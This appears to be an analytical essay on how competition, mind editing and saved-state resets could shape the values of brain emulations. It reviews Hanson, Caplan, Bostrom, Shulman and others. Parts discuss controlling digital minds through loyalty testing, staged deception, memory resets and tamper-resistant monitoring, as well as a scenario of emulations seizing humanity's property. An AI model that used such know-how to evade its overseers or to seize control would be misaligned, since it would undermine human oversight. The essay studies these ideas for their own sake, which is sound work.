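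Caplan treats docility and terror as parts of the same bleak scenario, but they would affect values differently. Owners who can rely on terror have less need for docile founders. They could copy the ablest person available, however resentful, and the copies would keep that person's values without being free to act on them. If the founders were docile, their copies would be docile too, and might go on obeying after the threats had stopped.

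In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson points out that, with destructive scans, the first emulations would come either from volunteers who expected decent treatment or from people killed against their will. Caplan answers that most humans wouldn't regard emulations as human and that humans would control the conditions in which the copies woke up. The need for volunteers gives the first founders some bargaining power, but it helps the ten-thousandth copy less, because that copy's owner already has the file. In his talk, Hanson acknowledged that mass slavery could surprise people who had signed up.

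Hanson also reviewed the economics of slavery and found no reason to expect all emulations to be slaves. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Bradley Hansen (2016) called the review too hasty and some of its statements wrong or contestable. These criticisms weaken Hanson's use of the history, but they don't establish Caplan's conclusion.

The two men tried to measure how much of the book depends on this dispute. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan, in *Hanson's Predictions*, used a random number generator to pick them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. Caplan judged 80 per cent of the claims wrong. Hanson counted Caplan's objections, got 63 per cent, and attributed half of those to Caplan's belief that emulations would be literally robot-like. Without that belief, the share would fall to about 32 per cent. The exercise shows how much depends on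 who gets copied, though five pages marked by one critic aren't enough to judge the book's accuracy.

Caplan went further, writing that standard theories aren't enough to get started because none of them predicts which people owners would copy. Hanson replied in *My Questions For Bryan* with a list of results that he said would hold for any founders within the normal human range, including low wages, fast growth, the length of careers, the size of cities and cheaper training. He seems right about these, but nearly everything on the list concerns wages and logistics, so Caplan's objection still applies to the part of the book about values.

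### Could the human-like stage last?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, liked the book and accepted most of its account of an early emulation economy. In *Book Review*, he asks what would happen once people started using the tweaks Hanson allows.

Hanson suggests that emulations might suppress their sexuality with a tweak that works like castration and could perhaps be switched on and off. Alexander says a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already greatly reduce sexual desire, and jokes that the tweak would arrive ten minutes into the new era. Existing stimulants can be addictive and harm the body, but an emulation has no body, and its owner can restore a damaged mind from a saved state. An employer could also apply a stimulant's effect to only some brain regions. Alexander also expects wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward system directly. If a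 boss controlled this stimulation, an emulation might never want to think about anything except its current task.

Alexander expects such tweaks to improve quickly, since researchers could run the kind of mass trials on copies that Shulman described. He sees the process leading towards what the philosopher Nick Land calls the Ascended Economy, in which companies trade with each other and no human purpose is left. He sees almost no interesting difference between an emulation and a machine by that stage.

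Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em* argues that Alexander underestimates how useful human behaviour is. Hanson says that breaks raise productivity even in motivated workers, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and that love and sex help people form and keep useful relationships. These traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects people to repair and repurpose them instead of removing them. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is the kind of worker an emulation economy would copy more or less as he is.

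This reply is weaker for spurs. The book cites research suggesting that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent per minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent per minute of rest, so a person needs to spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks. A spur that starts rested and ends after an hour needs hardly any. It also gains less from letting its mind wander to next year's opportunities or from friendships that take months to build. Hanson's defence fits the longer-lived copies much better, since they have to learn, plan and get along with colleagues. But spurs do most of the work, and an economy could drug them while keeping the longer-lived copies fairly human.

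Small gains might be enough to make a tweak spread. A commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that companies would have no reason to refuse an emulation that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing. That would save $50 a year on the lawyer who costs $500 a year to run, which is a large advantage at subsistence wages, and the researchers who found the tweak could charge a licence fee for it. The argument does not show how many such tweaks exist, or whether they could be combined without damaging the mind.

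It is also uncertain how long emulations would remain hard to edit. Tom West, a commenter on Caplan's review, couldn't imagine anyone achieving whole brain emulation without a vastly better understanding of the brain's parts. He thought its makers would then remove self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson answered that we know of no "self-awareness" part that we could remove while keeping the rest working. He is right that we know of none, but researchers in his scenario would have far better subjects and perhaps 1,000 subjective years to look for one. Hanson confines his claim to the early part of the era and says he can offer no long-term assurances.

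Alexander and Hanson also disagree about who should judge the result. Hanson asks readers to look at the new world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. Alexander thinks the residents would be happy working 18 hours a day because employers had selected people who feel that way, and he doesn't see why that should reassure anyone with other values. Their happiness is good evidence about their welfare, but it isn't evidence that the change in values was good, because the people most likely to object were never copied.

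### How much depends on the clock

Hanson, Caplan and Alexander all expect competition to favour minds that work more and have fewer desires outside work, but they disagree about how far this would go. Their agreement makes the direction of change more credible, but only for a lightly regulated economy that can copy people freely, since all three assume one.

The speed of the change is much less certain. Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources to hold growth back, and new obstacles to appear as it speeds up. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replies that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that people eventually overcame the obstacles. Two earlier jumps are some evidence that a third is possible, but they are too few to show that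 it would be of similar size.

The growth rate matters for values because Hanson's typical emulation speed partly depends on it. His emulations run 1,000 times faster than people so that they can finish a career before their jobs change. Suppose Caplan's upper limit is right, and the economy doubles every 7.5 years instead of every 15. A mind running 11 times faster than ours would then experience 83 years between doublings, the same as Hanson's emulations. Running faster wouldn't make labour cheaper, because cost rises with speed. If emulations ran at 11 times human speed and changed at the same rate per year lived, their values would drift about 90 times more slowly per calendar year than at the book's speed.

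Caplan's own warning about fast emulations depends just as much on how fast they run. He supposes that each generation of emulations has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, and calculates a risk of about 40 per cent per calendar year. That requires about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40 generations a year and a risk of 18 per cent. At 11 times human speed, the risk would be about 0.2 per cent.

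Hanson never presented the scenario as a firm prediction. Fitch notes that Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent overall. If the analysis were useless whenever those assumptions failed, the figures would imply that he gave the assumptions roughly a one in three chance of holding.

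One of those assumptions was that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. Hanson had asked experienced researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way, which implies another two to four centuries at the same pace. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside large surveys with much shorter estimates and hadn't asked any neuroscientists when emulation might arrive. AI has since advanced much faster than Hanson's estimate implied, so an era in which emulations do most of the world's work looks less likely than in 2016.

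## Evolutionary theory: what competition does once minds can be edited

In Hanson's model, founder selection slows once copies of the most suitable people fill the economy, because the next round has to wait until somebody changes. Editing removes that wait. A firm that wants a lawyer who will work for $900 can edit copies of a lawyer it already has, give them all the same contracts to work on for a week and keep the best, instead of searching for such a lawyer or hoping that ten years of practice will produce one.

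### Variants made to order

Natural selection acts on variants produced by copying errors and the shuffling of parents' genes. Emulations needn't have copying errors, since an operator can repeatedly check a copy against the original before running it, as Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He thinks new kinds of mind would keep appearing anyway, because nobody can fully predict the effects of learning, adding abilities and combining parts of different minds. Deliberate editing would add variants that somebody made because they might be profitable.

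An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed does a week of test work in about ten minutes. A week is too short to reveal an edit that causes a breakdown three years later, but a three-year test would take only 26 hours. Testing a thousand versions for that long would cost $1.5 million, at $500 for each year a version lives. Designing the edits might well take longer than testing them.

Edits can also stack until the result is unlike anyone who was ever born.

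In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala expects minds to lose their human features as technology loosens the constraints that made those features useful. Sotala compares this to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, they had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because the virus no longer needed the rest.

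However, the RNA only had to reproduce, while an emulated lawyer has to satisfy clients, so competition would preserve whatever she needs for that. Sotala's other example, fish that go blind after a few thousand years or less in dark caves, fits emulations better. These fish still have to feed, mate and avoid danger, and they lose only an organ that is no longer useful.

### The ratchet

Suppose competition has already pushed the price of a year's legal work down to $500, the cost of running the emulated lawyer who does it. A firm then finds an edit that makes her 10 per cent more productive. Edited copies can do the same work for about $455, and once there are enough of them, the price falls to that level. An unedited lawyer now earns $455 a year but costs $500 to run. She can accept the edit, live on savings or stop running.

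The firm develops its next edit on the edited lawyer, since nobody hires the original any more. Suppose each edit adds another 10 per cent and has a 5 per cent chance of damaging something she cares about that is unrelated to contracts.

| Edits so far | Price of a year's work | Yearly loss for an unedited lawyer | Chance of at least one such change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $455 | $45 | 5% |
| 5 | $310 | $190 | 23% |
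| 10 | $193 | $307 | 40% |
| 20 | $74 | $426 | 64% |

A side effect that spoilt her work would show up in the tests, and the firm would discard that version. One that only stopped her missing her sister, like the accountant's, would pass. Competition therefore keeps minds sane enough for their jobs but protects nothing else about them, and a copy that runs for an hour only needs to stay sane that long. In other cases the change in values would itself raise output, as when an edit removes the wish to be home by six.

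The process is hard to reverse even though the saved state still exists. After ten edits, anyone who restarted the original lawyer would lose $307 a year on her. Removing a single edit might not work either, because engineers would have designed the later edits for a mind that already had it. The edited lawyer may also prefer to stay as she is.

Bostrom suggests a partial safeguard he calls a safety pact. Before an edit, a person gives someone she trusts, perhaps an unedited copy of herself, the power to undo it if it changes her in ways she wouldn't have approved of. This could catch accidents. But undoing a profitable edit means giving up the 10 per cent, and rivals without a pact would keep it. Pacts would therefore mostly suit people who don't have to match their rivals' productivity.

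Alexander and Hanson disagreed about how many useful edits exist, which determines how far the ratchet goes. If there are only five, the ratchet stops at $310, and the original lawyer needs a subsidy of $190 a year to carry on.

### Renting out and deleting faculties

In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, the Mindless Outsourcers, the ratchet applies to taking minds apart as well as adjusting them. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience then advances until engineers can isolate a single faculty, such as language, and connect it to faculties from other uploaded minds. Faculties that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes everyone towards the standard.

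Uploads then start to rent mental modules, perhaps an arithmetic module for their accounts, then a language module to put their thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads their goals and manages their lives. Bostrom compares uploads who keep doing these things themselves to people who knit their own cardigans. They can enjoy it, but they are less efficient and fall behind those who rent.

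Renting a skill needn't change anyone's values. The danger comes when the upload deletes the parts of herself she no longer uses. If her own arithmetic takes up 3 per cent of her processing, deleting it saves $15 of the $500 she costs to run. But brains may not divide up that neatly, and the deleted part could also have been doing something else. The executive module is the most serious case, because another program then has to interpret her wishes. If it misinterprets them, she may no longer have the faculties to notice.

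Bostrom thinks this could end in a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. It might not if faculties have to fit one another so closely that roughly human-sized bundles work best. Economists give a similar explanation for why firms employ staff instead of buying in every task, which is partly that arranging each purchase adds costs. An upload would have the same reason to keep a faculty if passing half-formed thoughts to an outside module took more effort than finishing them herself. But Bostrom sees no strong reason to count on human-sized bundles working best, since human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

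In his second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drab, repetitive work. Selection for minds that don't need anything else would be enough to produce this outcome, even without any trade in mental faculties.

Bostrom notes that minds with wider interests could lose by running out of resources and dying out, or by surviving in undiminished numbers while their share of the world shrank. Their share can shrink very fast. Suppose unedited emulations start with half of all wealth and keep that amount, while everyone else's wealth doubles every month. After a year, the unedited emulations hold about 1/4,100 of all wealth. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because of what they could have done with the rest of the wealth.

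### Could an edit raise intelligence and nothing else?

The ratchet would threaten values much less if engineers could improve skills without changing anything else. Some edits might be that narrow. A better memory for case law, for example, shouldn't change someone's political views. General intelligence is a harder case, and there is an argument that raising it will alter a person's preferences unless engineers first have a theory of what preferences are.

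A firm can test whether an edited lawyer reasons better by giving her harder problems. To test whether she still wants the same things, it would need a description of what she wanted before, including what she would have wanted in situations she had never met, and nobody can write one. Her values consist of whatever her brain does when she has to choose, and an edit that improves her reasoning changes what her brain does. Rough checks, such as asking whether she still loves her husband, might work for people within the normal range but fail for a mind well outside it.

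If the argument is right, emulations can either stay about as intelligent as they are or become more intelligent and have their values drift. The drift might stop once they were wise enough to work out how to protect their values, but by then those values would have changed.

Small errors would also build up. A mind whose values have moved slightly has no reason to move them back, since it now prefers the new ones. If each edit shifts values by the same distance in a random direction, a hundred edits will typically take them about ten times as far from the start as one edit. If competition kept pushing them in one direction, a hundred edits could take them up to a hundred times as far as one.

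This is a good argument that the risk exists, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. The claim that a theory is necessary also seems too strong. A good translator can preserve the tone of a novel without a theory of tone, and readers who know both languages can judge the result. Similarly, an unedited copy could check the edited one by questioning it after each small edit. This check gets weaker as the two diverge, because the unedited copy eventually can't follow the edited one's reasons and so can't tell a better-informed opinion from an altered value.

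Some of the change might also be welcome. People's present opinions are an imperfect guide to what they would want after more thought, and a more intelligent mind might get closer to that. But an edit chosen to raise output would bring a mind closer to what it would want after more thought only by luck.

### Whether values and competition could come apart

Even if edits could change values, competition would not favour one set over another if all values did equally well. Suppose one lawyer wants to build an opera house and another, equally able, only wants to own more computers. The opera lover can see that money spent now won't grow, so she can work the same hours as her rival, make the same investments and build her opera house when the competition is over. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, discusses this idea as the "strategy-stealing assumption",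 a name he takes from an essay by Paul Christiano. It holds that good values carry no inherent disadvantage, because those who have them can copy whatever their competitors do.

But someone must still want an opera house at the end. The lawyer therefore has to spend time checking that each edit, and each successor, preserves that wish. Carlsmith lists indifference to value drift among the traits that could give some minds an advantage. Suppose a new edit that raises productivity by 10 per cent appears every month. A rival who doesn't care what her successors want takes all twelve in a year and becomes 3.1 times as productive. If the lawyer's checks let her take only six, she becomes 1.8 times as productive.

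Complete indifference would also be a mistake, because some edits would produce successors who give their money away or stop making copies. Competition should therefore favour lineages that insist on ambition in their successors but don't care about their other traits. Those traits, such as a love of opera, could survive only by chance.

Caution would be a disadvantage mainly while engineers keep finding new edits, because anyone who stops to check them falls behind. Once engineers have found nearly all the useful edits, a careful lineage can catch up, and whatever values have lasted until then are much more likely to survive. But discoveries might never run out, in which case the pressure on values could continue indefinitely.

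Carlsmith also separates labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a guard to protect her children doesn't need the guard to love them. He is thinking mainly of AI workers, but an unedited emulation with enough capital could also hire edited ones instead of editing her own mind to compete. Emulations who live on their wages would have to edit their own minds.

Competition might also preserve more than Bostrom and Sotala fear. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argues that harsh competition produced human values. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. He adds that competition doesn't make everything alike. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet they are very diverse, partly because when one type becomes common, types that specialise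 against it gain an advantage.

Millidge names conditions for this, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings, memory of who cheated and limited ability to calculate when cheating would benefit them. He acknowledges that artificial minds might not meet them. Minds that can read one another directly have less need for trust, and minds that can merge needn't bargain. Shulman's superorganisms, groups of copies willing to die for shared aims, would also weaken the conditions. Bostrom had already considered whether humour and art might survive as costly signals of ability, and thought that auditors who could inspect a mind directly would provide the same information using fewer resources.

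Commenters on Millidge's talk objected that machines could have working equivalents of trust and affection without extending them to humans, or without feeling anything. The worry about feeling is weaker for emulations, because they would start with human trust and affection. Competition would only have to leave these traits in place, whereas in Millidge's AIs it might have to create them. But his argument gives much more reason to expect that emulations would stay loyal to trading partners than that one would go on missing a sister.

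### Limits on competition

Carlsmith distinguishes races that everyone would like to stop from contests that some participants are happy to continue. In an arms race, all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement can help all of them. An agreement has nothing to offer minds that want growth for its own sake. (He calls them "locusts", and later says he regrets the word.)

The ratchet could be either kind of problem. If all 1,000 original lawyers disliked the edits, they could agree to refuse them, and only their clients would lose, but the agreement would fail if five of them didn't mind. Founder selection makes the second case more likely and means that any agreement would have to come early, since copies of the most pliable people may already fill the profession when the first useful edit appears.

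Bostrom doesn't think society could simply prevent such minds from arising. Some people alive now would gladly upload, copy themselves and give up leisure, and stopping new variants from appearing might require a static society that bans experimentation. He would rather change the incentives by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their human interests. In the lawyers' case, a tax of $50 a year on each copy with one edit would cancel its advantage. After ten edits the tax would have to be about $800, and the reward for evading it would have grown by the same amount.

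A single country could try this, but Bostrom expects countries without the tax to outgrow it. Selection would then continue between countries instead of between lawyers. A government that expected this might drop the tax before being overtaken. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could steer the process, because it would have no outside competitors. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that included a means of enforcement.

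Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three things that could in principle stop competitive pressure: world government, strong coordination between states and a strong advantage for defence. Bostrom's idea of a singleton covers the first and much of the second. A defensive advantage would instead let unedited emulations keep the hardware they already own without matching their rivals' output. They would survive, but their share of the world would still shrink.

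Sotala expects all efforts to make a singleton work to fail, though he gives no detailed reason. One difficulty is that a singleton's departments might compete for budgets and find that edited staff get more done. Bostrom recognises that a singleton would have to control its internal competition as well, and he doesn't claim to know that the bad outcomes would happen by default. He also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. That would be lock-in, where one set of values keeps control for a very long time because nothing can dislodge it. People would have to accept this risk before they knew how fast edited minds drift.

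## The opposing theory: saved copies could hold values still

Bostrom's singleton would have to keep its values while competition changed everyone else's. Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms describes how emulations might make that possible. Copying drives the change in Hanson's model, but it could also prevent change, because an emulation restarted from the same saved state every morning never has time to become a different person.

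Shulman (2010) expects competition to favour superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. His Oxford seminar abstract, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, compares them to social insects and multicellular life. A skin cell can die on schedule because the rest of the body carries the same genes. A deleted copy likewise leaves behind others who share all her memories up to the last save.

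### Ten years of the same morning

Suppose a court saves an emulated judge one morning and starts a fresh copy from that state for each day's hearings. A second court saves the same judge on the same morning but lets her keep running. The table covers ten calendar years, at human speed and at 1,000 times human speed.

| Arrangement | Copies started | Longest any copy lives after the save |
|---|---|---|
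| Human speed, left running | 1 | 10 years |
| Human speed, restarted every day | 3,652 | 1 day |
| 1,000 times human speed, left running | 1 | 10,000 years |
| 1,000 times human speed, restarted every calendar day | 3,652 | 2.7 years |
| 1,000 times human speed, restarted after every day lived | 3.65 million | 1 day |

In the tenth year, the judge who restarts after each day lived begins work with exactly the attitudes she had on the first morning. Each copy may drift a little during her day, but the changes never add up because the next copy starts from the same saved state. The fast judge left running has lived 10,000 years by then, and nobody can say what she would think about burglary. Resets have to follow lived time, because a fast judge who restarts once per calendar day lives 2.7 years between resets.

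The drawback is that the restarted judge never learns anything, including any law newer than the save. The court could leave her notes, but notes can carry values as well as facts. If each copy reads her predecessors' opinions of earlier defendants and adds her own, the values in the file can drift even though the saved judge stays the same. Shulman suggests saving a new state once an emulation has learned what a longer job requires. If the judge trains for one week a year and the court then saves her again, her lineage accumulates ten weeks of experience per decade instead of ten years' worth. The court could also run last year's save to question this year's judge.

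Owners can also test a saved state. Shulman proposes psychological examinations, staged situations and direct observation of the running software, until the owners clearly understand an emulation's loyalties. What they learn about one copy applies to the next, which is much less true of human recruits.

Even thorough testing might not be enough for a large population. If 10,000 copies all refuse a bribe in staged trials, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than three in 10,000 would accept one in similar circumstances. If a billion copies then face such a bribe, up to 300,000 might take it. Many copies could also fail at once, since an argument that corrupts one will probably corrupt the others. Anyone who stole the file could try arguments on it until they found one that worked.

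### Why deletion would pay

Suppose an emulated lawyer wants her own life to continue, so she sleeps and takes evenings off. She works eight hours a day at an average of 70 per cent of her best, so her computer produces the equivalent of 5.6 hours of peak work. If the computer ran one fresh copy after another, it would produce 24 hours of peak work, or 4.3 times as much. Once enough lineages worked this way, competition would push the price of her year's work from $500 down to about $117, and she could no longer pay for her computer. These numbers are invented, but Shulman argues that when competition is intense enough, even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for hardware.

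He expects a bigger advantage from testing methods of education on many copies, because those gains accumulate. Lineages that experiment on themselves gain most when the useful methods work only on their own members, because rivals can copy a way of teaching contract law that works on everyone. To recover the cost of the experiments, a lineage also has to limit the number of improved copies so that their wages stay up. A superorganism could keep to that limit without patents or courts, because its members would want the same thing.

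Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would lead them to accept deletion. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity, rather than personal identity, matters in survival. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built a duplicate elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she would die. As Shulman notes, the survey covered only a person's successors. A deleted copy has no successor, only siblings who share her past, so the survey is weaker evidence about her case.

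Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die once for her country might do it a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects. Even someone who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to make them loyal to each other. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she gets more of what she wants if each cares about the other.

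A government could outlaw all this, but Shulman expects countries that allowed superorganisms to outgrow those that didn't. Countries with superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. He imagines two powers that could each destroy the other in a first strike, but would lose 90 per cent of their own population to retaliation. Ordinary individuals on the attacking side would face a 90 per cent chance of death, whereas a superorganism could replace its lost copies by doubling its population a little more than three times. The example assumes that the saved states and enough factories survive the retaliation, but a sensible enemy would try to destroy them.

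### What resets leave unchanged

Resets stop divergence, but they don't undo the effects of founder selection. If the copies in the lawyers' example restarted every morning, four-fifths of working lawyers would remain monarchists as long as the resets continued. But resets would prevent the next round of sorting, because no copy would run long enough to become willing to work for $900.

Choosing which state to save is another kind of selection, among moments in one person's life. An employer searching for peak productivity might find it on a morning when the lawyer had just quarrelled with her husband and wanted to think only about work. She would normally have got over the quarrel by the weekend, but her copies would begin every day in that mood.

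Members of a superorganism may also need to agree on very little. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply to the paper, says they only need to put the group's needs, as its leaders define them, above their own lives. Owners who tested for that loyalty could then have a stable army without knowing or caring what else its soldiers believed.

Resets also keep values fixed only until the lineage adopts a new template. If a rival finds a more productive one, the editing ratchet begins again, as Shulman recognises. Saved states make it possible to keep values fixed, but a lineage under heavy competition may be unable to do so without losing to its rivals.

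### Peace treaty or police state

Shulman therefore gives most weight to how superorganisms could control competition itself. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of a trusted saved state. Fresh copies would replace them after short periods of work, so their ideology would never drift. He thinks there might be as many of these copies as there are other residents.

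Two states that distrusted each other could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies from its own superorganism to a joint monitoring team, which would run inside an open-source program designed to protect it from tampering. All members would see the same information, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code.

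The monitors would also regularly return to their saved states, forgetting whatever they had seen. A country could therefore let them inspect its military secrets without much fear that a rival would learn them. In Shulman's account, adding more lineages to such an agreement could eventually produce a global singleton. The singleton could limit copying and risky editing everywhere, ending the competition that makes the ratchet so hard to resist.

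This is an ingenious answer to a decades-old problem in arms control, but a monitor who forgets secrets also forgets how someone deceived her. The same trick could work every day unless the team sent out a warning before each reset.

Shulman says the same officials could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human dictators die, their officials lose faith, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds. A regime with a saved ruler, staffed by copies of one loyal saved state, would have none of these weaknesses. The method favours neither outcome, so the result depends on whose saved state is copied and who controls the copies.

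Shulman concludes that superorganisms make a singleton with bad values more likely and endless competition less likely. He doesn't estimate which effect is larger. He also warns that emulations might already have "quite inhuman values" by the time they formed a singleton. He advises shaping the first emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation. This is sensible but assumes that the people choosing those emulations have some freedom to look for benevolence as well as output.

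### Hanson's reply

Hanson thinks Shulman exaggerates how much coordination depends on shared values and underestimates the drawbacks of sharing them. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that organisms and organisations usually share values more on small scales than on large ones, with more agreement within a brain than within a species, and more within a firm than within a nation. He is right about the past, but past firms could not employ thousands of copies of the same person.

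He also doubts that values are separable from the rest of a mind. He suspects Shulman pictures them as a small file that is easy to install throughout a large system. If values are bound up with skills and knowledge, parts of the system that adapt to different conditions may develop different values, and those differences could be hard to detect and correct. That seems plausible for brains, but a restart copies the whole mind, so nobody has to locate the values in it.

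The objection is more serious once copies train for different trades. Suppose a lineage fills 1,000 trades, each taking five years to learn. It will need 1,000 saved states, each with five years of experience that the others lack. Resets can stop further divergence but can't undo those five years without also undoing the training.

Hanson's best point is about innovation, because it shows what a lineage gives up by staying stable. If copies learn different things, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that knows everything they learned. A lineage that keeps only one version would have to use the emulation that is best on average, who may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman suggests saving new states after training, which helps, but each new state is another branch that can diverge. The loss from keeping one version should be smallest for short, self-contained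 tasks, which make up most of the work in Hanson's *Age of Em*.

He adds that genetic and cultural evolution have already adapted people to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. This is a reasonable guess, but evolution never acted on teams made of copies of one adult. The easiest way to make such a team loyal might require little change to anyone's mind.

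Hanson also argues that property, contracts and trade could achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values. The threat of starvation has long been enough to make farmers use their land efficiently, without a superorganism. An emulation could agree, before making a copy, that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. This would favour people who peacefully accept such terms, but Hanson expects that to take much less selection than devotion to a superorganism would. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from other lineages, and applying the same rules within a lineage would cost little.

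This seems right for a market with working courts. It is less convincing for two heavily armed states with no court above them, and it doesn't explain who would staff the courts. But for drift, it hardly matters whether a copy ends after a day out of loyalty or because she agreed to it in a contract, since she has equally little time to change either way.

Hanson concludes that groups with shared values might grow somewhat larger than they are now, but not to include all of civilisation. In a note added to the post, he accepts that workers copied from one intensely trained emulation would find it easier to agree on values. His reply therefore weakens Shulman's route to a singleton much more than the claim that a single lineage could keep its values fixed.

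### How long the same values could rule

Shulman returned to the subject with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Their paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but much of it applies to emulations too. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that this is likely or desirable.

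The first step is to prevent files from decaying. Digital error correction stores information with enough redundancy that a computer can find and repair damage. Suppose a government keeps five copies of a saved judge at different sites, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being lost on any given day, and replaces any lost copy by the next day. If the losses are independent, the chance of ever losing all five on the same day over a billion years is about one in 2,700. But a war could destroy all five on the same day. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that institutions could be stable enough that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt them.

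Preserving a file doesn't guarantee that the institution using it will keep behaving the same way. In *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an EA Forum discussion of AI safety, one commenter accuses another of attributing "a magical quality" to error correction by assuming that it works across every level of a system. Error correction can confirm that the judge's file hasn't changed, but not that she will apply her old principles sensibly to a kind of mind that didn't exist when the court saved her.

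A vote among several copies wouldn't necessarily help either, because the same bad argument might fool all of them. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions the extreme remedy of preventing all reasoning that could plausibly change anyone's values. This would also end progress in philosophy. Few people would want to live under that rule, but a regime that cared only about its own survival might adopt it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill responds to the objection that the effects of anything we do now will eventually fade. His summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, lists developments that could make those effects last, including AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings. He contrasts AGI-enforced institutions with the Supreme Court, which has to interpret the US Constitution.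 A country with saved copies of the people who wrote its constitution could run them and ask what they meant. MacAskill isn't very confident that these developments will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth trying to influence.

Hanson answers in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so nothing would be locked in for ever. That would not help anyone living under the wrong saved state before then. He also notes that MacAskill, who worries that cultural evolution could entrench one culture, wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Shulman's joint monitors could supply that power, but anyone who later wanted to abolish it would have to overcome them.

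### What the copies would go through

Keeping one fast judge's values fixed for ten years takes 3.65 million copies of her, each ended after a day. If emulations matter morally, this could be a very large wrong. Bradley and Saad examine similar methods in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) through the story of Emma, an emulation that a fictional company called OpenMind builds in 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers.

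OpenMind wants Emma to be useful and safe. It makes her believe she has escaped and watches what she does. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. Even when she behaves well, it regularly erases her memory so that she has no chance to plan a rebellion. To keep her productive, the company returns her to earlier states before she tires or declines with age. For many office tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. One stage of this lasts about 10 million subjective years, or just under two calendar years.

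Bradley and Saad identify ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs her. It creates her to use her, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political say. They don't claim that a typical emulation would suffer all ten. But some of the wrongs are hard to separate from the methods. Shulman's staged situations, for example, rely on deception, because they would reveal little about the loyalty of an emulation who knew they were staged.

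Bradley and Saad argue that keeping backups at best reduces wrongful destruction by increasing wrongful creation, and they ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys the backups. The judge's backup preserves everything up to the morning of the save but nothing that any later copy thought or felt.

Consent is a more promising defence for Shulman's emulations than for Emma, because OpenMind starts shaping Emma before she can agree to anything. The judge could agree to daily deletion before anyone copied her, so each copy would wake up remembering that she had just agreed.

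But Bradley and Saad say that consent must be informed, which is difficult when the tests rely on deception. The judge could agree in advance to unspecified deception, as volunteers for psychology experiments sometimes do, though those volunteers usually learn the truth afterwards. Bradley and Saad also want stronger evidence of consent when a procedure would normally harm someone and isn't mainly for her benefit, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. Someone who consents may also change her mind later. A copy of the judge might do so an hour before her deletion, and the court might never find out, because the next day's copy would agree again.

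The problem remains even if we are uncertain about consciousness. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more, and unreasonable to put the chance that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, running 3.65 million copies of the judge would mean deleting an expected 36,500 people. They don't think expected values must settle every decision, but they point out that nobody would let an airline impose risks like these without a very good justification.

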